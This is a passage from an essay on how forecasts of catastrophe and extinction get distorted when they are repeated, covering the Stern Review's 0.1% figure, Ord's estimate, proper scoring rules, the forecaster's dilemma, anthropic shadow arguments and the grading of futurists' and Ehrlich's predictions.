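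Meyer's article also reported that only two disasters in the past two thousand years, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, are known to have killed more than a tenth of humanity. Two in two thousand years is 0.1% a year, which happens to match the famous figure for extinction. The two plagues are some evidence for a 0.1% yearly chance of losing a tenth of the world's people, but they don't support that figure for extinction.

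### The copies and the correction

Other writers changed the claim further. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, wrote in Fortune that the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1% chance of extinction in any year. Geier also converted the 1 in 120 lifetime risk of a fatal crash to 1.2%, when it is 0.8%. *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, posted by HughPickens.com on the technology site Slashdot, credited the 0.1% to the Global Challenges Foundation and described it as the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. HughPickens.com probably linked the figure to those two dangers because Meyer had mentioned them in the sentence just before it. IBTimes UK listed the dangers in the foundation's report as the events most likely to cause human extinction, although the report covered anything that might kill a tenth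 of the population.

Mistakes like these help show who copied whom, and scholars use copying errors in the same way to sort medieval manuscripts into families. Meyer described the Global Challenges Foundation, which is Swedish, as based in the UK. Five days later, Geier called it the "UK-based" Global Challenges Forum. Two writers who had each looked up the foundation would be unlikely to make the same mistake about its country, so Geier's article probably draws on Meyer's or on something both had read.

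The correction began with a scathing Tumblr post by a critic who had checked the Stern Review and found that the 0.1% was an assumption in a modelling exercise. The Global Priorities Project responded with errata in which it accepted the main criticism, linked to the post, and explained how the wording had changed. According to Sandman, the critic and the project agreed about what had happened but disagreed about how deliberate it was. The project also persuaded The Atlantic to change its article and add a note saying that the earlier version had presented a modelling assumption, "the .01 chance of human extinction per year", as a vetted scholarly estimate.

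The correction is also wrong. A 0.1% chance is .001, so the correction multiplied the figure by ten. Anyone who calculated the risk over a century from the yearly risk in the note would get 63% instead of 9.5%.

*The end is nigh!* (Cook, 2016), an article for the bioethics site BioEdge, attributes the 0.1% to unnamed "scientists" and repeats the 9.5%, even though Cook knew about the errata. It reports that a mathematician had reviewed the calculations and that the Oxford team had to add nuance and context, which would leave a reader thinking that somebody had made an arithmetic mistake. Fortune's page still carried Geier's version without a correction in spring 2026. Faye Flam, the journalist who had asked Sandman for comment, wrote a story about the episode for Bloomberg News, but the editors decided on 17 May, less than three weeks after Meyer's article, that readers had lost interest,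 and the story never appeared.

Sandman thinks the Oxford team did about as much as anyone could expect and that their main point still holds, since people wear seat belts in case of an unlikely crash and could reasonably take precautions against an unlikely catastrophe. That argument is right about precautions, but it doesn't support the comparison, which was the part that made the news and depended entirely on the 0.1%.

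Sandman recalls a similar case from 2004, when Marty Meltzer, an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, entered assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic into a program called FluAid, which produced a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. News organisations widely reported this as the number of deaths the agency "predicted" from bird flu.

### One chance in six, of what?

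Unlike the Stern figure, Toby Ord's best-known number is a forecast, and it has changed in a different way. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, so the chance of extinction alone can't be higher than 1 in 6 and may be much lower.

Extinction and existential catastrophe are easy to confuse. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, an article by Steven Stern (2023), asks about extinction in its headline but correctly quotes Ord on "existential catastrophe" a few lines later. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a ministerial lecture given in May 2026 and published by the Australian Treasury, defined extinction as the complete loss of our species. It then gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of "such a catastrophe", although his figure is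 for existential catastrophe. The lecture adds that surveys of experts have produced similar figures. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk did give a median of 19% for extinction by 2100, but the domain experts in the 2022 tournament gave 6%.

Michael Aird's 2020 database of existential-risk estimates, which includes the 2008 figure, shows how a secondary source can prevent this sort of drift. Each row records who made the estimate, when, and exactly what was estimated, often in the original words. Aird labels Ord's estimate "total existential risk" and copies beside it Ord's warning that the numbers show only the right order of magnitude. He enters the astronomer Martin Rees's "no better than fifty-fifty" as the odds that our present civilisation survives the century, which is not the same as humanity surviving it. One column records whether Aird had properly read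 the source, which he had not done for Rees. Aird leaves out the Stern Review's number because it "was not actually meant as an estimate".

### A consensus that wasn't, and a disputed quotation

People can also attribute a few researchers' forecast to scientists in general. In the 1970s, a few researchers thought that dust and smoke from industry might further cool the northern hemisphere, which had cooled slightly since the 1940s. Newsweek and other magazines ran alarming stories about the possible cooling. People who distrust climate science often say that scientists predicted global cooling in the 1970s.

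Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck tested the larger claim that cooling was the scientific consensus in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (2008). They searched journals from the mid-1960s to the end of the 1970s and sorted the relevant papers by whether they pointed towards cooling, warming or neither. Far more papers pointed towards warming than cooling. The count depends on judgements about how to classify each paper, but reclassifying a few wouldn't make cooling the consensus.

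People also repeated some of the supposed predictions without their conditions. In 1976 James Hays, John Imbrie and Nicholas Shackleton published a paper in Science that linked past ice ages to slow changes in Earth's orbit. They projected a trend towards extensive northern glaciation over the next several thousand years, and stated that this ignored any effect of human activity. The columnist George Will later quoted the words about glaciation as a warning from the 1970s, without the timescale or the condition, which made the projection look like a failed prediction of an imminent ice age.

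In November 1970, Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in less than a decade. Historians and critics of AI have repeated the line ever since as an example of the field's overconfidence, though Minsky maintained that Darrach had misquoted him.

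Repetition can't settle whether Minsky said what Darrach quoted, because every later quotation goes back to the same page of Life. A recording or Darrach's notes might settle it. Without them, the fair course is to print Minsky's denial beside the quotation and leave the quotation out of any score for his accuracy. Critics can instead cite a 1967 textbook in which Minsky undisputedly wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

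### How citation and AI answers distort claims

Chosen examples like these can't show how common distortion is. The neurologist Steven Greenberg tried to measure it for one medical belief in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). The belief was that in inclusion body myositis, a rare muscle disease, the muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected the papers that discussed this belief and mapped which cited which, to see whether each claim traced back to data.

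A few laboratory papers supported the belief and several others weakened it. Later writers repeatedly cited the supporting papers and largely ignored the rest. Review articles with no new data then cited the supporting papers and one another, which gave readers many more ways to arrive at the belief. Some authors also cited a paper's hypothesis as fact. The same thing happened to Stern's 0.1%, but here the writers were scientists addressing other scientists in peer-reviewed journals.

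Greenberg studied only one belief, presumably because something about it looked wrong, so the results can't be used to estimate the error rate of science in general. But they show that a long list of references may rest on very few observations.

AI assistants add another step between a reader and the original. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from public broadcasters in many countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. The journalists rated the answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and how well they separated fact from opinion. A large share of the answers had at least one significant fault. The most common serious problem was sourcing, where an answer gave no source for a claim or cited a page that didn't support it.

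The companies have since replaced those models, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to assistants at the end of 2026. The study also tested questions about the news, not about forecasts. But a misplaced citation would be especially harmful to someone tracing a probability of extinction, who may take a link as proof that somebody checked the figure. An assistant that had found the articles by Geier, Cook and HughPickens.com could truthfully cite three pages for a 0.1% yearly risk, all based on one misread assumption. Assistants are very useful for finding the document where a figure first appeared, but the reader still has to open it and find the sentence.

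### Checking before the announcement

After an embarrassing failure in March 1998, astronomers who track asteroids learned to check alarming forecasts before announcing them. Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid observations, had announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028 and that a collision could not be ruled out. News media around the world reported the story. Within about a day, other astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, and the longer record showed that it would pass well beyond the Moon.

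Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated that the observations Marsden already had were enough to rule out an impact in 2028. A second calculation before the announcement would have shown this without a new photograph.

The union then set up a voluntary review. An astronomer who found a worrying orbit could send the data and the calculation to a small group of specialists, who would check the result independently and reply within three days. Today, automated systems in the United States and Europe independently calculate impact risks from the same observations, and their operators compare results in serious cases. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a public notice when an object larger than about ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.

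The network did this in January 2025 for 2024 YR4, an asteroid that might have struck in December 2032. The published probability climbed to about 3% in February and then, within days, fell almost to zero. Many headlines treated the rise as growing danger and the fall as a reprieve, but this is how the estimate for an asteroid that is going to miss often behaves. Suppose astronomers know only that it will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that Earth, about 12,700 kilometres wide, sits on that line. (The line is invented and ignores the pull of Earth's gravity.)

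| Length of the line where the asteroid may cross | Is Earth on it? | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | Yes | 1.3% |
| 400,000 km | Yes | 3.2% |
| 100,000 km | No | 0% |

Better observations shorten the line. While Earth remains on it, Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the probability of impact rises even though the asteroid hasn't changed course. Unlike Marsden's announcement, the 3% was a sound calculation from the observations available that week, and astronomers did not have to retract it. The agencies had explained in advance that it would probably drop to zero.

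Forecasters of human extinction can't copy all of this, because two teams with the same observations of an asteroid should get nearly the same answer, but two philosophers with the same books may not. Still, one person outside the project could check the Stern figure without making a second forecast, by comparing the wording of the Stern Review with the pull quote. A Tumblr user did this within days of publication.

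### Tracing a number

The same check is open to anyone who meets a forecast in an article, a speech or an AI answer.

1. Copy the sentence exactly, with the event, the deadline, any condition, and the person or body it credits.
2. Follow the citation back one document at a time until you reach one that cites nothing earlier. If a link is missing, search for the number together with any odd phrase or mistake that travels with it.
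3. Read the pages around the number in that first document and find out how its author got it. Stern's team assumed theirs, Ord judged, the surveys asked people, and the asteroid agencies calculated.
4. Compare the first wording with the latest, and write down each change to the event, deadline, condition or owner.
5. Search for what came afterwards: errata, a denial, a revised forecast.
6. If the trail stops at a document that doesn't explain its number, or at a quotation that the speaker disputes, record that and give the number no weight until something better turns up.

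Forecasts can lose their caveats when they are repeated. Aird's database lists the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, along with the remark that this is "kind of a random number". Christiano also expected to give different numbers if asked again. A table that listed only experts' names and percentages would omit both caveats.

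Later commentary on a forecast is evidence when its writer has done work that the forecaster had not, or has since learned something from the forecaster. Peterson, Connolley and Fleck went back to the journals and counted papers. Aird checked an earlier published collection of estimates against the report of the 2008 conference, and concluded that the collection was probably wrong to list the conference's forecasts as having no time frame. The Tumblr critic found an error, Minsky's denial is a reply from the forecaster himself, and Sandman's email records the wording of a correction that many readers of the first version never saw.

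An article that only repeats a number is not further evidence for it, however respectable the publisher. The claims in an article often have to be weighed separately. Cook's article, for example, is decent evidence that the Oxford team corrected its report in May 2016, but it is not evidence about the chance of extinction.

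## Scoring probabilities, and why extinction cannot be scored

A single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecast may still have been good. To compare forecasters over many predictions, statisticians use a scoring rule, a formula that turns each stated probability and its outcome into a score.

### Why honest forecasts score best

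Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed one of the best-known rules. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters were tempted to predict something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out what would score well than to work out the weather. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the modern version of his rule is:

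Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is a penalty, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

The logarithmic score is also a penalty, equal to the negative natural log of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. For an event given probability p, that is −ln(p) if it happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

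Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30% chance of a flood this year. The table shows the average penalty she should expect for each probability she might announce. For comparison, the last column uses a cruder rule in which the penalty is the size of the error.

| Announced chance of a flood | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
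| 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, she does best by announcing the 30% chance of a flood that she believes. If she believes the probability is q and announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Under the cruder rule, she does best by announcing 0%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if forecasters can never expect to gain by misstating their beliefs.

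The two proper rules score small probabilities very differently. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 1.00, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. People who forecast catastrophes often disagree about small probabilities by factors of ten or a hundred, and such differences barely change the Brier score.

A score also needs something to compare it with. Brier gave an example of ten forecasts in which it rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.095 on the scale from 0 to 1. Someone who had announced 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21, so the forecaster had managed to tell wet occasions from dry ones.

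### Finley's tornadoes

The most natural way to mark a forecaster is to count the percentage of correct calls, and for rare events this can be very misleading. The classic example comes from J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, who forecast in the spring of 1884 whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the combined results:

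| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

But Finley's forecasts contained real information. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and under 1% of his other forecasts. Gilbert suggested a measure that ignores the easy "no tornado" successes and subtracts the hits that a random guesser would have made. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts would have scored about 1.8 hits by luck, since tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions:

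(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.22

The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead took the share of tornadoes that Finley had correctly forecast and subtracted the rate of false alarms, 28/51 − 72/2,752, which gave 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a third formula, which gave 0.14. All three formulas showed that Finley had skill, but they gave different scores because they weighted misses and false alarms differently.

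Finley's skill shows in his Brier score only if he states probabilities. If we read his forecasts as 100% and 0%, he scores 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for always saying 0%. If he had said 28% when conditions looked favourable and 0.9% otherwise, he would have scored 0.015, better than always saying 0%. Those two percentages come from the results, so he could not have known them exactly in advance. Someone who says every year that humanity won't go extinct has a perfect record so far, but that record is as uninformative as that of someone who never forecasts a tornado.

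### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines published after the 2008 financial crisis, such as "He told us so". It also describes what followed the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

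An invented example shows the problem with judging forecasters this way. Suppose a town has five great floods in a century. Each year, one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a flood and another gives 90%.

| Forecast every year | Average Brier score, all 100 years | Average Brier score, the five flood years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 |

A forecaster who predicts a flood every year for a century looks accurate if people check only the years when it flooded. If people check forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, a problem Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma.

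A simulation with 10,000 outcomes showed that scoring forecasters only on extreme outcomes can favor the worse one. An ideal forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of the ideal forecaster's forecasts. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecaster and 1.61 for the extremist. The ranking reverses only when outcomes are hard to predict, as catastrophes normally are.

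*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate if they know that nobody will examine their false alarms.

Examiners can avoid this problem by grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For example, an examiner might count how many of the years given a 90% chance of a flood had one. Examiners can also focus on extreme events without rewarding alarmists by scoring forecasts of whether the outcome would pass a high threshold on every occasion, including the quiet ones. Using such a score, Lerch and colleagues found a penalty of 0.018 for the ideal forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

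A related bias affects questions with distant deadlines, including many about AI. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster gives 100 different events a 30% chance of happening by 2035, and that 30 of them happen, spread evenly over the decade. By 2030, about 15 questions have been settled, all with a "yes", because nobody can record a "no" until the deadline. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) reports this type of bias in data from the forecasting site Metaculus and notes that it is easy to remove. One way is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even those already settled.

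### What a quiet year shows about extinction

Extinction reverses the forecaster's dilemma, because people can check forecasts of it only if it doesn't happen. If humanity survives to the deadline, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of p gets a Brier score of p². If humanity doesn't survive, nobody is left to calculate the score. The best (lowest) recorded score will therefore go to whoever said 0%, whatever the true risk was. With rain, forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe, but a forecaster who believed the risk of extinction was 10% and cared about reputation would do best to say 0%.

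Survival does still carry some information, because it is more likely if the risk is low. Compare a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year with one who puts it at 1%. The first gave a quiet year a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 99%, so each quiet year favours the first forecaster by a ratio of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. These ratios multiply from year to year. To find how many years n it takes to favour the lower estimate by ten to one, we solve:

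(0.999 / 0.99)^n = 10

n = ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 254 years

Humanity's survival through the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons in 1945 favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the lower one about a 68% chance of being right.

If two forecasters give extinction a 1% and a 0.1% chance in a given year and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores for that year are 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.001² = 0.000001, a difference of 0.000099. Two weather forecasters who give 30% and 31% chances of rain on a day that stays dry differ by 0.0061, about 60 times as much.

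Real forecasts can take much longer to tell apart. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 1%. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05 to 1. If we treat each forecast as a constant yearly risk, it would take about 3,500 years of survival to favour them by ten to one.

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes are different because humanity has been exposed to them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) did the same kind of calculation using the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about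 one in ten. They therefore consider a risk above 1 in 14,000 almost ruled out and a risk above 1 in 87,000 unlikely. They stress that these limits do not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear and biological weapons.

### Do survivors see a biased past?

These calculations treat survival as evidence of low risk. Some researchers object that anyone alive to look would find that humanity had survived, even if the risk had been high. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the long list of failed doomsday predictions should not reassure people, because nobody would be here to make the list if the world had ended.

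The post relies on *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). The paper argues that historical records understate the frequency of catastrophes that could have killed all observers, because anyone who can read the records lives on a planet where none did. Its term for the part of the past that this bias hides is "anthropic shadow". In its main example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one.

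Of 1,000 imaginary inhabited planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive it on 50 of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was one in two, which is 5.5 times higher. The deadlier the eruption, the bigger this factor. For a disaster that nobody could survive, the three conclude that we can draw no confidence at all from history.

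"Anthropic Shadow" suggests that Earth's crater record may show no giant recent impacts because such an impact would have prevented us from being here to observe it. It applies the same criticism to a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived billions of years of more energetic cosmic-ray collisions. It recommends evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as craters on other bodies in the solar system or exploding stars in other galaxies.

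The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming that the true chance is 50% and working out what survivors will find in the rocks. A geologist has to do the reverse and estimate the chance from the rocks. That estimate must also take into account that people are more likely to survive on a planet with few eruptions.

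The imaginary planets also illustrate this. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 calm ones, each with a 10% chance. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

| What happened | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption, people alive | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people alive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, nobody left | 450 | 90 |

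A geologist who doesn't know whether her planet is calm or dangerous finds no trace of an eruption. Of the planets with such a record, 900 are calm and 500 are dangerous, so the odds are 1.8 to 1 that hers is calm. She would get the same odds if she ignored the anthropic shadow and compared the 90% chance of no eruption on a calm planet with the 50% chance on a dangerous one. If she finds an eruption, both methods give odds of five to one that her planet is dangerous, so she doesn't need to correct the record for the anthropic shadow.

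Someone who takes survival for granted would look only at the inhabited planets. Of these, 99% of the calm ones and 91% of the dangerous ones have a clean record, so a clean record favours "calm" by only 1.09 to 1. This leaves out that 910 calm planets are inhabited but only 550 dangerous ones are, which favours "calm" by 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.8 again.

In this example both kinds of planet exist. The case is harder when there is only one Earth and nobody knows its risk. Some people say that our existence can't count as evidence there, because we could never have observed our own absence. Thomas replies with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill studies the Earth's history and sees that life has survived for a very long time, which she can clearly treat as evidence that deadly eruptions are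 rare. Jack knows the same history, and the only thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. It's hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

A critic can still reject one assumption. Thomas holds that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, for example by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads. Others would apply that principle to an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who they are or when they live. On learning this, that person should shift towards possibilities in which fewer people ever live. This is the reasoning behind the "doomsday argument" that humanity will probably end sooner than we think. Thomas expects the choice between these two approaches to be controversial.

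Philosophers have not settled how to reason from the fact that we exist. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) keeps a term in its calculations that favours a smaller total number of humans, although Neal argued in 2006 for dropping it. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats the existence of life as evidence, but acknowledges that its argument fails if we should take that existence for granted.

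The dispute often makes little difference to the numbers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how their upper limits on natural risk would change if humans could study their own past only after some unlikely development, such as language. In their simplest model, correcting for this never raised the limits by as much as a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few species that survived long enough to study their past would have got there unusually quickly and would have a short history, whereas ours is long. The correction becomes large only if the development needs a nearly fixed time of around 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible because chance affects almost all biological and cultural change. Thomas thinks even the small correction is a mistake.

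Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), estimated the risk of cosmic disasters from how late the Earth formed, to avoid the bias. They concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters happen at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. According to Thomas, the simple calculation from the age of the universe gives 4.5 billion years, less than twice as long.

Thomas's argument about the original claim is more convincing. The 2010 example gives no reason to multiply a risk estimated from history by 5.5, and the Jack and Jill example makes it hard to see why survival should not count as evidence. Failed doomsday predictions therefore offer some reassurance, but only a little about nuclear weapons and newer technologies, because 81 years is a short record.

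### What events can still settle

Smaller catastrophes happen often enough for forecasts of them to be scored. A forecaster can give yearly probabilities for a pandemic that kills a million people, or for an asteroid impact big enough to destroy a city, and everyone can see whether it happens. Extrapolating from these events to extinction assumes that the largest disasters follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. Ćirković and colleagues considered this extrapolation for asteroids and warned that it isn't clear where to begin it, and that long-run averages can hide changes in the number of dangerous objects.

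Near misses are closer to extinction itself. Ćirković and colleagues describe the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, as perhaps the one existential catastrophe that almost happened, since it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. The risk of extinction from such eruptions is their frequency multiplied by the chance that one kills everybody. Geologists can estimate the frequency from the rocks, but estimating the chance of extinction requires some other kind of reasoning, because a near miss shows only that survival was possible.

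A forecaster can also divide a path to extinction into steps and give a probability for each. The steps below are invented, but their probabilities multiply to the tournament's figures for extinction from AI by 2100 (3% from experts, 0.4% from superforecasters).

| Step | Worried forecaster | Sceptic about progress | Sceptic about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches a stated level of ability by 2040 | 60% | 20% | 60% |
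| If so, it escapes human control by 2100 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| If so, everyone dies by 2100 | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Extinction | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

If AI does reach that level by 2040, the worried forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.16 for the first step, and the sceptic about progress will get 0.64. The difference, 0.48, is almost 5,000 times the difference between the scores of the 0.1% and 1% forecasters after a quiet year. The test is fair only if the forecasters fix the wording and deadline in advance and accept a score whether or not the step occurs.

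The sceptic about extinction and the worried forecaster disagree only about whether a loss of control would kill everyone. They would get the same scores on the first two steps, so those scores would give no reason to prefer either one's estimate of extinction.

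## How past forecasts of catastrophe turned out

People have forecast famines, nuclear attacks and pandemics for decades, and many of the deadlines have now passed. Websites that collect failed doomsday predictions can't show how often forecasters fail, though they make such forecasts look worthless. Suppose people published 1,000 dated warnings in the last century and 300 came true. Someone could still fill a page with 50 failures, and could fill the same page if only three warnings had come true.

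### Choosing and grading a fair sample

To find out how often forecasts come true, a researcher has to choose the sources before knowing how their predictions turned out. The sources might be every issue of one magazine from the 1970s, or everyone on a list someone else compiled. The researcher then collects every prediction from them, including the successful ones, and copies the original wording with its dates and conditions. It also helps to write the grading rules in advance and have the predictions graded by someone who didn't make them.

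Forecasters tend to grade themselves generously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions about technology were right. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions on a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support that figure, and counted 4 of 59 as correct, or 7%. Luu also graded other people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists; the best scored 10%, and several had made predictions too vague to grade. As Luu points out, a futurist can build a reputation with a 4% success rate by making 500 predictions and publicising the 20 that came true.

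In the same year, Holden Karnofsky judged a different group much more favorably in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that long-range predictions are usually wrong. He asked the firm Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without knowing how accurate they had been. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky counted the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead.

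| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Score leaving out the ambiguous and near misses | Score counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the higher scores and called the overall record "fine". Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, though he would leave out the truly ambiguous cases. Arb's totals combine near misses with ambiguous cases, so Luu's rule would give a score somewhere between the last two columns. The choice matters most for Asimov's predictions about what technology could do. He had 11 right, 4 wrong and 8 ambiguous or near misses, so he scores 73% if those 8 are left out and 48% if they count as wrong.

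Luu's other objections would lower the scores further. Arb marked one passage as "unambiguously right" although it only asked whether computers might make professional sport less interesting, and Luu wouldn't count that as a prediction. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

Luu and Karnofsky also disagree about 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. Volunteers had graded them from 1 (true) to 5 (false). According to Luu, Karnofsky relied on a total that pooled all the grades, 12% of which were "true". Volunteers could skip predictions, so those graded by more volunteers counted for more. Luu instead averaged the grades for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Averaging can be harsh too, because a prediction that four volunteers call true and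 a fifth calls false averages 1.8, which rounds to "weakly true".

A forecaster's score can depend as much on the grading rule as on the forecaster's ability. Luu gives the software engineer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 when his predictions are read exactly as written, but 7 or 8 out of 9 when they only have to get the direction of change right.

Forecasts of catastrophe should first be graded strictly on their dates, because people act on those dates. A government that stores grain for a famine in 1975 gains little if the famine comes in 1995. A second, looser grade should also be recorded, since someone whose date for a real disaster was a few years too early knew more than someone who never saw it coming. Neither grade means much without some idea of how difficult the predictions were. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by taking the safe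 side against people with wild opinions. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction, but Karnofsky admits there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

### Ehrlich's famines and Ehrlich's metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. This forecast was clear enough to check strictly. Famines struck Ethiopia, Bangladesh, Cambodia and other countries in that decade, but they killed a few million people at most, and the world death rate fell.

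Ehrlich's defenders often credit the "green revolution" with preventing the famines he forecast. This spread of high-yield wheat and rice, already under way in India and Pakistan when the book appeared, greatly raised harvests and may have saved many lives. But Ehrlich had ruled out this defence by writing that the famines would come whatever anyone did. If he had written that hundreds of millions would starve *unless* harvests rose quickly, the forecast would be much harder to fault.

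Anyone grading the forecasts also needs the first edition because, as Luu recounts, Ehrlich later changed "1970s" in the opening to "1970s and 1980s". Luu also recounts that Ehrlich later still denied ever making predictions.

Ehrlich's famous bet was about the prices of raw materials. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet that they would fall, and Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. All five became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

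The bet between Simon and Ehrlich was about metal prices, not food or deaths, though writers often treat its result as a verdict on *The Population Bomb*. Simon was also lucky with the decade. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet with metal prices from other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half the time.

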